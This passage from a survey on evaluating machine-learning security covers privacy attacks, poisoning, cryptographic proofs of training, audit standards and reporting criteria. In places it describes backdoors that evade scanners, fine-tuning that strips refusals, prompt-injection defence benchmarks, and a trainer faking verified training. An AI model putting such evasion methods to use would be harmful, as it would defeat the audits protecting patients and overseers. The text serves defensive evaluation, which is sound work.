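A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no list of tests can do, and differential privacy is the best example. It also limits membership inference, extraction of a single record and the influence of a few poisoned records. *SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a fourth use. If a patient withdraws her data, a sufficiently private model may not need retraining, because it never depended much on her record.

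This is the strongest candidate for a unifying guarantee, but it covers only the effect of a small number of records. It doesn't rule out harmful behavior learned from hundreds of poisoned records or thousands of ordinary notes, and it doesn't cover altered inputs, model stealing or secrecy during training.

The premise means that no fixed list of tests is enough, but proofs still hold as long as the attacker stays within the proofs' assumptions. For backdoors, the limit is partly mathematical, because under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient scanner can detect all of them.

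### 5. Results do not add up

In the experiments with Landseer and Amulet, defences interfered with one another and affected other risks. Attacks can interact too. Wang and Luan cite evidence that poisoning can make membership inference easier. Interactions can also help defenders. For example, a company can alter its model's answers so that any copy trained on them contains a backdoor.

Some guarantees can be added together, such as the *ε* values of separate private training runs, but only when they cover the same property. Nobody has a general rule for combining a privacy guarantee with a robustness result, and Wang and Luan list the lack of guarantees that combine across defences as an open problem. Nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible, so one may still be found.

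Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed in 2021 that researchers had studied interactions between risks only in pairs. Twenty defences make 190 pairs but more than a million combinations, so testing them all is impractical. A hospital has an easier task because it only needs to test the combination it uses. Wang and Luan suggest launching several attacks together or in sequence, with at least one attacker who knows the defences. They also suggest reporting the worst-case success rate, how much each attack helps the others and the loss of utility.

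### 6. Later training can void earlier results

Further training can invalidate the results of safety tests. In one case, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo a model's refusals. Differential privacy doesn't have this problem. If a hospital publishes a model trained with differential privacy and somebody trains it further without access to the original records, the guarantee for those records stays the same, because the further training is a calculation on weights that are already public. Any new records need their own protection.

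When results do expire, the hospital can rerun the tests, but it has to pay for them and know that the model has changed. Knowing this may be difficult if a supplier updates the model without notice. A test report can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so anyone with access to the weights can check whether they are the ones the evaluator tested.

### 7. Confidentiality can deny access

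A white-box membership test needs both the model's weights and the records being tested, so if a supplier won't reveal its weights and a hospital can't reveal its patients' records, neither can run the test alone. Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) offered part of an answer, arguing that developers should collect evidence during training instead of relying on inspection afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further, arguing that re-running parts of a training run in a data centre both sides trust could verify practically all of the run's properties. The two sides would first have to agree on such a data centre.

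A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a checker confirm that a calculation was correct without learning its secret inputs. In a proof of training, the trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights without disclosing them. The trainer then turns each training step into a very large set of equations and proves that the hidden values satisfy them all. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) warns that many published training proofs are not zero-knowledge, because they assume that the checker can see the model and its inputs.

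Proving a computation takes a lot of computing resources because the proof must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

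*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving something about the finished model instead of the training. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss, and the supplier commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the supplier can't tune the model to them. The supplier then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the stated score.

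Other prototypes check only a sample of the work. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every training step, then replays a random 1% of the steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded result. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies spot checks to private training. Ordinary graphics processors compute and clip the gradients, while a trusted execution environment on the main processor adds the noise, keeps the official copy of the weights and recomputes some steps.

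Hardware can also sign records of what it did. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends an earlier system, *Laminator* (2024), to large language models. Each signed record links the fingerprints of an operation's inputs and outputs, so a checker can follow a chain from a dataset to a fine-tuned model to one of its answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) loads a supplier's weights and an auditor's secret test questions into the same protected environment, which publishes only the score and a signed statement of how it was computed.

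| Prototype | What it certifies | Scale | Cost | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of LoRA fine-tuning, cited by Xia and colleagues | Every step was correct | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the step itself | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Liang and colleagues | A hidden model's score on chosen text | Up to 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens at the largest size | Cryptographic assumptions |
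| Liu and Sharma | Which data the run used | 100 million to 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Software that the trainer can't forge |
| Ge and colleagues | Training followed DP-SGD, with spot checks | Language models | 4 to 15% more time than ordinary DP-SGD | The processor's maker |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Which inputs produced which output | 4 to 8 billion for fine-tuning and testing | 1 to 13% more time when reading data from disk | Intel and NVIDIA |
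| Schnabl and colleagues | A score on a safety benchmark | 8 billion, compressed to 4 bits | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an unprotected GPU | Amazon, which makes the hardware |

### What the prototypes have and haven't shown

The full proofs are still too slow for most training. At 2 to 4 minutes a step, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported. A laptop could check its final proof in under 0.2 seconds.

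A proof also shows only that the trainer ran the declared program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a dishonest trainer whose "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Every step would pass verification, so somebody still has to read the program.

Liang and colleagues' proof system comes closest to a common interface because it can report a loss, a fairness gap, a membership signal or a safety score. But it only certifies the test and doesn't improve it. The membership check, for example, is only the model's loss on one text, the simple attack that LiRA was designed to improve on. The supplier also sees the test texts, so a patient who wanted to check for her own record would have to give it to the supplier. The timings are totals of separate benchmarks on synthetic numbers, not complete audits of real models.

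Spot checks are cheap, and their weakness is easy to calculate. If each step has a 1% chance of a replay, a trainer who cheats in *k* steps escapes the replays with probability

0.99<sup>*k*</sup>,

which is about 5% for 300 steps but 99% for one. Liu and Sharma spread the cheating evenly through the run in their tests, where it is easiest to catch. Someone who put all the undeclared data into a single batch would probably get away with it, although the effect on the model might also be weaker. The practical version relies on disguised software running on the trainer's own machine, and a determined trainer has every reason to take that software apart.

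Ge and colleagues found that cheating in fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable increase in membership leakage in the attacks they tried. They note that other attacks might do better, so the certificate is weaker than a proof that every step was private. They also found that ordinary rounding differences between processors can hide cheating, because the checker has to tolerate small mismatches. Their system limits the total mismatch as well as the mismatch in each step.

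The hardware records are the most practical option today, but the published overhead figures are easy to misread. Recording a survey of one dataset's contents raised the running time from 332 to 577 minutes, an increase of 74%. Chantasantitam and colleagues report 42.5% because they divide the extra time by the new total. Their baseline machine was already in confidential mode, so neither percentage includes any slowdown from that mode itself. Their threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware.

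Schnabl and colleagues' audit was expensive largely because they ran the model on ordinary processors. They expected protected graphics processors to reduce the cost to about five times that of running the model unprotected, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest that it could now be much lower. Another limitation is that the audit covered a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. If a hospital deployed the uncompressed model, the audit's certificate would not cover it.

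A model's owner can even prove a robustness or similar guarantee while keeping the weights hidden. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports proving such a guarantee in 45 seconds for a small classifier of handwritten digits, with layers of only 20 neurons. Confidentiality and evaluation are therefore compatible whenever the check is an ordinary calculation. For large models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required, so the premise describes a lack of practical methods rather than an impossibility.

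### Checks that need outside judgement

Many safety checks depend on a doctor's opinion or a laboratory result, so they aren't ordinary calculations. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) that some such checks have no zero-knowledge proof, even if both sides can spend far more time than the check itself takes.

The argument works roughly as follows. Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A dishonest company could pick any molecule, invent the test results and then follow the honest procedure. Its messages would look just like an honest company's. The checker could catch the lie only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any procedure that reliably catches liars must therefore reveal the secret. The proof uses an idealised source of random answers, so it shows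 that no method works for every such check, but particular checks may still be possible.

The result changes if the outside source signs its answers. Chiesa and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every check of this kind then has a zero-knowledge proof. For example, a hospital could have its own doctors grade a model's advice about real patients and sign each grade. An outside auditor could then verify the overall result without seeing anyone's notes, but would have to trust the doctors to grade honestly and keep their signing keys safe.

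## What existing standards and laws require

A hospital could ask the supplier for a certificate instead of running its own tests, but the certificate's value would depend on the kind of document it was based on. A vocabulary defines terms, so that the supplier and the hospital mean the same thing by "membership inference". A list of controls sets out what people must do, such as keep logs or test a model before release. A test with a pass mark sets the result the model must achieve, for example that a stated attack identifies no more than 1% of training patients at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The main official documents on AI security are vocabularies and lists of controls, and the closest thing to a pass mark is in a European draft.

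### Common terms and general advice

NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides a vocabulary, and using it is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the machine learning life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they include a glossary. NIST published the current edition in March 2025 to inform other standards and future guides. The taxonomy sets no requirements, but its definitions could be useful in a contract. If the hospital asked for results against a white-box attacker "as NIST defines it", the supplier couldn't substitute a weaker attacker who knows only the model's architecture.

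NIST's newer work is closer to a list of controls. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards, such as an inventory of its software, but doesn't set scores for models. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy (SP 800-226) likewise explain how to judge a stated *ε* without requiring any particular value.

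Two international standards offer advice. The first, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, was published on 14 October 2026. It describes how organisations of any size that develop or use AI can detect and mitigate threats to their systems. According to a consultancy's guide, ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, it covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. The standard also has a clause on how protective measures interact, which experiments on combined defences have shown to be a common problem. The guide criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, so a hospital worried that a model might recommend the wrong dose without being attacked would find little help in it.

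ISO/IEC 27091, *Cybersecurity and Privacy — Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection* (2026), is the companion standard on privacy. It reached the final draft stage on 13 July 2026 and offers guidance on identifying, evaluating and treating privacy risks. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, an earlier draft covered membership inference, data extraction and model inversion, and suggested general controls such as limiting access, anonymising data and filtering outputs.

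Such advice could prompt a hospital to consider membership inference, but it would still have to choose the attack, the number of shadow models and the false positive rate. Chen and colleagues ran several attacks on the same models and found that these choices matter a lot.

### Requirements without a number

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets out requirements in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Companies don't have to follow it unless a contract or law requires them to.

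The duties depend on an organization's role. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators deploy it, and data custodians control the data. A hospital that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own records and uses it on the wards has all three roles. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the security risks | Include poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in the analysis |
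| Hostile inputs | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks | Monitor for changes in behaviour that could affect security |
| Testing | Test every released model as part of a security assessment | Use independent security testers |
| Training data | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access | Check that outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public data |
| Public data | Document where it came from and how the model uses it | Record the web address and the time of collection |
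| Outside models | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Make sure that outside providers follow the standard |
| Updates | Tell users before updating a model | Repeat the security tests after a major update |

This is a list of controls, and the evidence consists mostly of records, such as inventories, risk assessments, audit trails and test findings. A developer could probably meet every requirement without running a membership inference attack, because checking the model's outputs for leakage is only recommended.

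The requirement on hostile inputs sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. The RobustBench results suggest that nobody could meet the requirement if "withstand" meant resisting every attack. ETSI accepts that some risk will remain after a company has applied the controls, so an assessor has to decide how much is acceptable.

ETSI refers to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing whether a system conforms. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that document as still in development. ETSI's technical report on testing, TR 103 910, offers metrics for correctness, robustness, bias and security, along with ways to test for them, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. An assessor could use these metrics, but a technical report can't require a developer to reach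 a particular score.

Another specification, TS 104 008, deals with models that change after an assessment. In announcing it, ETSI (2026) argued that a one-time audit is no longer enough and proposed automated checks that continue after release. This concern fits the evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training. However, repeating a test will not reveal problems that the test cannot detect.

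### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. They must also keep technical documentation that includes test reports, and tell users what levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect.

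Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and suit the system's purpose, but it lets providers set the numbers. One supplier of scan classifiers might choose a robust accuracy of 80% at a budget of 2 brightness levels, and another might choose 50% at a budget of 8. Both could comply if they justified their choices, and the hospital couldn't tell from the two figures which model was more robust.

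The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to carry out adversarial testing and protect the model's cybersecurity, but it doesn't set a score for the model to reach.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A diagnostic model sold as part of a medical device would probably fall into the second group. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI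 approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary standards before the requirements took effect.

### The standard meant to fill in the detail

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards at the European Commission's request. Providers don't have to use them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. ETSI's standard doesn't have this status. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes it only as positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions.

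CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), usually called prEN 18282, is the draft standard that covers attacks under Article 15. CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it on 12 January 2027. If there are no further delays, providers of stand-alone systems would have nearly 11 months between publication and the date the rules apply.

Its stated scope goes beyond a list of controls to include "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. It has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks, on what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and on which events in a system's lifecycle should trigger new tests. These are the right subjects, because differences in attacker knowledge and test conditions explain many of the conflicting results in the research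 literature.

The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria, where a pass mark would normally go. According to the table of contents, this clause starts on the same page as two other testing clauses and the start of the documentation chapter, so it can be no more than a few paragraphs long. That leaves little room for numerical limits on each type of attack. The clause more likely sets out how a provider should choose and justify its own limits.

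Two of the draft's principles make fixed limits seem even less likely. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft also says it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. Both are sensible given the state of the research, but they leave a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the documentation.

### Comparing the frameworks

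In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations against six security goals for AI services. The goals are:

- keeping the model and the application built on it confidential;
- keeping users' data and training data confidential;
- making sure the model follows its rules despite attacks;
- giving customers the model and the bill they agreed to;
- keeping the service available at a bounded cost;
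- making it possible to trace outputs and audit behaviour.

A framework "covers" a goal if it lists specific threats or requirements for it, and "partly covers" it if it deals with the goal only through general governance or a related category.

The main gap is in the fourth goal, which Zhou and colleagues call service integrity. They define it precisely. For every request *x*, the service must satisfy

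*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ *t*,

where *S*(*x*) is the distribution of answers from the service, *M*\*(*x*) is the distribution from the model in the contract, *D* is an agreed measure of distance and *t* allows for harmless numerical differences. The bill must also match the published price for the tokens actually used. None of the seven groups requires providers to let customers check either condition.

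Violations do occur. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a model) from nine commercial providers in 2024. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the original model. A hospital could therefore be using a different model from the one that passed its safety tests. Gao and colleagues' method needs only about ten answers per prompt, and it typically detected altered models 77% of the time. But it requires a copy of the original weights to confirm a model's identity, and it can't check whether the provider billed correctly.

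The ratings are less reliable than this finding. The AI Act gets only partial credit for the first three goals because its requirements apply to a limited set of systems and models, but the stated rating rule doesn't include scope. Article 15 lists concrete threats, including confidentiality attacks and adversarial examples, so under the rule the Act should arguably get full credit for at least some of these goals.

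The rule also gives a document credit for mentioning a subject, even if the document doesn't require anyone to act on it. The OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in applications built on language models, gets full credit for the first three goals and for availability, so it scores higher on those goals than a law that carries penalties for providers.

The comparison includes NIST's general risk management framework but leaves out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, ISO/IEC 27090 and the ETSI standard. The ETSI standard is the most important omission, because it requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes (fingerprints) of any model components they make available to others. Including it would narrow the gap for downloaded models, because a hospital could confirm that it has the right file by checking the hash of its downloaded weights against the published one. The gap would remain for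 online services, because a hospital that only sends prompts to a supplier's server never receives the weights.

### Would fixed pass marks help?

Without a common pass mark, a provider can choose the attack, the budget and the limit, and report that its model passed. A regulator would have to dispute each choice, and a small hospital may have nobody qualified to do so. With a fixed test, providers' claims would be comparable and small developers would know what they have to achieve. RobustBench shows that a fixed test can work when everyone accepts the same budget and definition of success.

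The main argument against a fixed pass mark is that it can write a weak test into law. The prompt injection results in *AutoDojo* illustrate this. If a regulator had required that the best of the four earlier attacks succeed at most 10% of the time, the DataFilter defence would have passed and the PIGuard defence would have failed, even though DataFilter did worse than PIGuard against the newer attack.

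Standards also change slowly. ISO and IEC began work on 27090 in 2022 and published it four years later, while automated attacks on language models now improve within months. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure for publishing European AI standards faster. If the national members respond favourably to a draft, CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This could make mistakes last longer. If they apply the procedure to prEN 18282, a weak test spotted during the comment period might not be corrected until the second edition.

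A single threshold can also be wrong for some uses. A film site could tolerate a model that mislabels a third of altered reviews, but a hospital couldn't accept the same error rate for tumours. Developers may also train their models to pass the official test without making them any safer.

A standard is most at risk of locking in a weak test when its pass mark is a measured attack success rate. A limit of 5% on a named attack can become meaningless as soon as somebody publishes a better attack. If the standard instead required a proved bound, such as an *ε* of at most 2 for each patient, a better attack couldn't make that guarantee obsolete, although an error in the proof or the program could still invalidate it. Somebody would still have to decide whether 2 was the right balance between privacy and accuracy.

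## What a standard set of criteria would contain

Even without fixed pass marks, a standard could specify what every evaluation has to report. At present, two tests of the same defence can be impossible to compare. Dang and colleagues give an example from federated learning involving centered clipping, a defence that limits how far each participant's update can shift the shared model. Two teams tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs against participants who had deliberately mislabelled their data. One team reported 52% accuracy when a quarter of the participants were malicious. The other reported an error of about 90%, or roughly 10% accuracy, once more than 12 participants were malicious. The first team had also divided the photographs less evenly among participants, which usually makes such a defence work worse. The published figures don't show whether the defence collapses somewhere between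 the two settings or the tests differed in some other way.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from the leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. The papers mostly used machine learning to detect threats such as malware, but the same mistakes occur in tests of attacks on models. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Sometimes the reviewers couldn't tell whether a pitfall was present because the text didn't explain how the researchers had split the data or chosen the settings. A reporting standard could at least require papers to include these details.

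The closest existing template covers latency attacks, which make a model slow or expensive to run. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, ask every evaluation to report five things:

- the threat model, including the attacker's budget;
- the cost of the attack in a unit that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as the number of tokens generated, alongside any measured time;
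- the normal cost used for comparison;
- the effect on the whole system, such as missed deadlines;
- whether the attack faced any defence.

They add that no single number describes a latency attack. Leakage, poisoning and harmful behaviour need most of the same items and several more.

### The claim and the version tested

An evaluation should begin with a claim that a test could prove false. A hospital, for example, could test the claim that someone who has the weights and a patient's full record can identify at most 1% of training patients while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other people. "The model protects privacy" is too vague to test. The claim should also name the asset, or what needs protection, because it isn't always obvious. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a cancer drug will work.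 All the training patients had cancer, so the asset is the list of who they were. A reader can check this criterion by comparing the claim with the measurement. For instance, a result for each clinical note doesn't support a claim about each patient.

The report also has to identify the training stage, the exact checkpoint (with a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights), and any filters, system prompt or compression in use.

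The recorded training settings need the same protection. GRAIMATTER, the project that produced the DARE UK recommendations, also built testing software for research environments, the secure platforms where researchers analyse confidential records. The software saves a copy of the model's settings when training ends. One sample report concerns a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Somebody had trained it with a minimum of 2 patients in each final branch of a tree, which can expose individuals, and had then changed the recorded minimum to 10. The software compared the changed settings with its saved copy and recommended against releasing the model.

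### The attacker's budget

The threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, with the budget in units a reader can convert, such as queries, poisoned records, computing time or money. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker, with white-box access where possible.

Gu and colleagues separate the one-off cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and they include the cost of failed attempts. Suppose an attack on the hospital's model costs $5,000 to develop and $2 per patient, and works on one patient in ten. Trying it on 1,000 patients costs $7,000 and exposes 100 people, or $70 each. At 100,000 patients, it costs $205,000 and exposes 10,000, or about $20 each. A report that gave only the $2 would make the attack look far cheaper than it is. Gu and colleagues also warn against dismissing an attack on a safety-critical system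 because it is expensive, since someone may pay a great deal to delay one decision.

Studies of federated learning need to report extra details. Dang and colleagues ask for the number of participants, the share that is malicious, how the server selects participants in each round, how the researchers divided the data, and the random seeds. Many researchers divide the data with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter *α* controls how different the participants' data are. A small *α* might give one hospital nearly all the tumours and another nearly none. With the seeds and the script that divides the data, a reader can recreate the same division.

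### Worst cases, adaptive attacks and a range of strengths

An average score can even fall within the range of chance. In an example from DARE UK, an attacker scores 100 training records and 100 others. He is certain, and right, about ten records in each group, and guesses at random about the rest. His AUC is

0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6,

because 19% of random pairs include at least one record he is certain about. Pure guessing on this many records would usually give anything from 0.38 to 0.62, so the attack looks like chance even though it exposes ten people with certainty.

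An evaluation should report the average result, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and the result for the most exposed records, whether real or planted canaries. If several hospitals contribute data, it should also report each hospital's results separately. Readers can check the rates if the report gives the counts behind them.

The criteria should also define "worst case". In DARE UK's worst-case test, the tester knows which records were in the training data and trains an attack on half of the model's outputs. The tester has ideal knowledge, but the attack uses only the model's confidence for each record and, unlike LiRA, doesn't estimate how hard that record is for the model. A better attack could identify more people, so DARE UK goes too far in describing the test as guaranteeing, as far as possible, that a released model is safe. DARE UK's software sensibly runs LiRA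 as well.

Testers should also try an adaptive attack on every defence, because many defences have failed against one. The report should explain how the attack deals with each part of the defence, which other attacks the testers tried, how much effort they spent, and whether they designed the defence themselves. Readers with access to the system can then try attacks that the testers did not.

New attacks need to be tested against ordinary defences. Gu and colleagues describe a re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues of four attacks that slow down object detectors by filling an image with phantom objects. Each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of objects the detector finally reported. But the detector reaches that number after the slow step, in which it compares overlapping candidate objects and discards duplicates, so capping the final number can leave all the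 slow work in place. Any evaluation has to measure the quantity that causes the harm, which here is the number of candidates entering the slow step.

The criteria should require results at several attack strengths, because a defence can look excellent at one strength and useless at another. This happened with DP-SGD against a backdoor when the number of poisoned records grew. The range should include a strength at which the attack ought to succeed. If the attack still fails there, the test is probably faulty. For federated learning, Dang and colleagues recommend varying both the share of malicious participants and how unevenly the data is divided, until the defence fails.

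### How certain the numbers are

A report should give raw counts, intervals and the number of independent trials, which is easy to miscount. Gu and colleagues point out that timing one hostile input a thousand times measures noise in the clock rather than the effect of a thousand attacks. Each trial should be a separate attack input or, for a shared service, a complete run. Similarly, a hospital that attacks one trained model many times learns little about how the result would vary if it retrained the model.

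Evaluators have to choose the attack's threshold using different data than they use for the final score. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of the papers they reviewed were at least partly affected by data snooping, which means using information that wouldn't be available in practice. A reader can look for a separate tuning set and check that its records don't appear in the final test set.

The comparison groups must also differ only in the property under test. Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It caught 96% of the malware, but 85% when both kinds of app came from Google Play. One of its strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store. Membership tests have the same flaw when the members and non-members come from different years.

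Finally, the report should state how common the target is. If a share *A* of the people an attacker considers were in the training data, DARE UK gives the probability that an accusation is right as

*P* = *A* × TPR / (*A* × TPR + (1 − *A*) × FPR).

Nobody knows *A* for a future attacker, so the evaluation should give *P* for several values.

### Utility, cost and side effects

A defence can pass any security test by making the model useless, so evaluators should report the model's accuracy on ordinary data with each result, both overall and for groups that the defence might harm. They should also report how much computation it takes to train and run the model, compared with an undefended version on the same machine. Dang and colleagues add memory, communication and energy, and ask researchers to state whose energy use they counted, because a federated system shared by hospitals, for example,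 can appear to use little energy if the figure covers the server but omits the hospitals' computers.

Evaluations should report ratios together with absolute amounts. Gu and colleagues cite DeepSloth, an attack on a model split between a device and the cloud. It raised the response time to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image datasets. That was 22 times the normal time on one dataset and 1.5 times on the other, because the normal times were different.

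Whether a slowdown matters also depends on the rest of the system. Gu and colleagues consider a process that normally takes time *T* and has a deadline *D*. One stage accounts for a share *f* of the normal time, and the attack makes that stage *A* times slower. (This *A* has nothing to do with the share of members above.) If the stages run one after another, the system misses its deadline only when

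*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

Suppose a hospital's scan triage takes 20 seconds, has a deadline of 60 seconds, and spends 10% of its time on the stage under attack. To make it miss the deadline, an attacker must make that stage more than 21 times slower. A tenfold slowdown gives a total of 38 seconds, which is within the deadline, while a thirtyfold slowdown gives 78 seconds. In one attack on a self-driving system, the tracking stage became 454 times slower on average and the whole camera system 28 times slower. Reporting only the tracking figure would have exaggerated the attack's effect on the system.

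To find a defence's side effects, evaluators need to measure other risks with and without it. Gu and colleagues describe AESOP, an attack on a chain of models. Defences such as limited queues and confidence thresholds didn't neutralise the attack, and left the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data. A test that measured only delay could have counted the second outcome as a success. Since no hospital can test every side effect, the report should list which risks were tested and which weren't, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

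### Evidence that others can check

Evaluators should label each result as coming from a proof or an attack. They should list a proof's assumptions so that readers can check them against the program, and they should never report a failed attack as "0% risk".

Other people also need the code, data splits, random seeds and a record of the software versions. Published code often isn't enough by itself, as the Landseer team found when only 14 of 35 defences ran and gave consistent results. A reader can run the code on a clean machine to check whether this criterion is met.

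The choice of target model matters as much as the code. Researchers usually attack models they trained themselves, which may not be well trained. *SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 910 image classifiers published by others, covering 42 datasets. On CIFAR-100, the public models without a security purpose averaged 78.5% accuracy, while the target models in well-known papers on membership inference and model stealing averaged 69.0%.

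Some attacks and defences behaved differently on the public models. More accurate models were harder to steal among ordinary public models but easier to steal among the low-accuracy models published with security research, so a study of weak models could lead a hospital to expect the wrong trend. A backdoor detector called Neural Cleanse flagged 20.9% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of those trained on pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues had assumed that these models were clean, and they confirmed that the alarms were false by inspecting the supposed triggers by hand.

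They recommend testing new methods on at least a few public models. That is good advice, but their collection contains only image classifiers, and its newest design dates from 2022. Public models also vary in quality, and someone who downloads one may not know exactly how it was trained.

A result from a realistic model may not transfer to the hospital's own model. Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four attacks on object detectors, and all four failed on other versions and sizes of the same detector. DARE UK's team ran more than a million attack experiments on models trained on health records. For random forests, some settings gave an attack AUC of 0.5 (no better than guessing) on one dataset and 1.0 (complete success) on another. The team concluded that staff have to attack the particular model researchers want to release.

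### What forces a retest

An evaluation should list in advance the changes that would invalidate it. Further training, compression or a new data source changes the model. A new system prompt or filter changes its behaviour, though not what the weights have memorised. Publishing weights that were previously available only through a web service gives attackers direct access to them. A better attack can make a result obsolete even if the model hasn't changed, so the list should also include a date by which somebody must check for better attacks.

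Some changes require repeating only some of the tests. For example, a differential privacy guarantee for the original records still holds after fine-tuning on other data, but the results of safety tests may not. The report should list which tests each kind of change affects, so that a reader can compare the list with the current fingerprint, settings and date to see which tests need repeating.

Dang and colleagues propose repeating the attack tests before each deployment, monitoring the model in use, and being able to return to an earlier version. DARE UK adds that the hospital should be able to approve a model for a limited period and recall it if the risk becomes unacceptable. It also recommends storing the data and the training program, because nobody can reproduce the model without them when a problem emerges. For a medical device, they may have to be kept for 15 years.

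### Where the criteria conflict

Openness helps readers check a result, but it can help attackers too. If the hospital publishes a working attack on a model that is in use, anyone can run it. If it publishes a defence that depends on a secret, such as a planted watermark, a thief may learn how to remove the watermark. DARE UK suggests confidentiality agreements, under which testers see researchers' methods without publishing them, but outsiders then have to trust the testers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and the results, give the secret key or the working attack only to independent testers, and assume in the tests that the attacker knows everything except the key.

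Publishing detailed results can itself compromise privacy. A list of the most exposed patients would help a defender, but it would also show an attacker whom to target and confirm that those patients were in the data. Publishing results for canaries instead avoids this, but it is uncertain how well canaries represent real people.

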